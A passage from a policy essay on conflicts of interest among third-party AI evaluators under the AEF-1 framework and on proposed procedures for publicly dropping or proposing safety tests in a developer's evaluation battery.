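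AEF-1 also requires that the company under assessment does not control the evaluator, but it does not expressly rule out control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control. The open letter is stricter than AEF-1 because it excludes evaluators owned or governed by any frontier company, though it might still allow a small investment. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about family and friends, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't prevent a company from using future access as leverage.

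The objections to AEF-1 are stronger than the argument from shared funding. A common donor is a reason for caution but doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. METR takes donations but no payment for its evaluations, although KSL reports that companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But METR's admission about working relationships supports Bak-Coleman's point about future access, a problem that no disclosure form can fix.

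The Forum could easily close some of the gaps by asking about the past four years, pending job offers and close relatives. Banning everyone with such ties would shrink the pool of testers, because many of the people who can test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Someone with a recent tie could instead disclose it and help to run the tests, while a colleague without one decides what to conclude from them.

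### Procedures for changing the battery

SB 53 gives the public an explanation only after a company has changed its framework. OpenAI likewise explained its removal of persuasion when it published the new version, so outsiders could only object to a decision it had already taken. A developer could instead announce 60 days ahead that it plans to drop a test, and give its reason along with the evidence for it:

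| Reason for dropping a test | Evidence to publish |
|---|---|
| Saturated | The last few models' scores, and their scores on the replacement |
| Faulty | The number of tasks checked and the share with faults, with the same check on a test that the model passed |
| Duplicate | The correlation with the remaining test, and any risk that only the dropped test covers |
| Too slow or expensive | The time and cost of the last run, and what a shorter version would miss |
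| Danger no longer relevant | What has changed in the threat model |

For a company that releases models every month or two, the notice period might mean running the old test on one more model, which takes little work if the test is automated. If a test has leaked or turns out to be dangerous to run, the company should stop using it immediately and explain later. If the company wants to drop a test that its latest model failed, an outside specialist should first confirm the reason for dropping it. Under this rule, Wren 4's developer would have needed a specialist to confirm that the privacy test was faulty.

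Developers know their models best but have a stake in the results, so they should not be the only ones to suggest tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats these conflicts of interest, and the information and skills that evaluations require, as key issues in dividing the work between companies, governments and third parties. If outsiders can propose tests, a developer can use their ideas while still running the tests itself.

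A proposal would need to include a threat model, a few sample questions, a cost estimate and a statement of the proposer's interests, since some proposers will be selling the test they recommend. The developer would reply in writing within, say, 90 days. It could accept the test, try it on an older model or reject it with reasons. It would then add the proposal and the reply to the selection record. If OpenAI had used such a procedure before April 2025, anyone could have proposed a sycophancy test, and the company would have had to accept it or explain why not.
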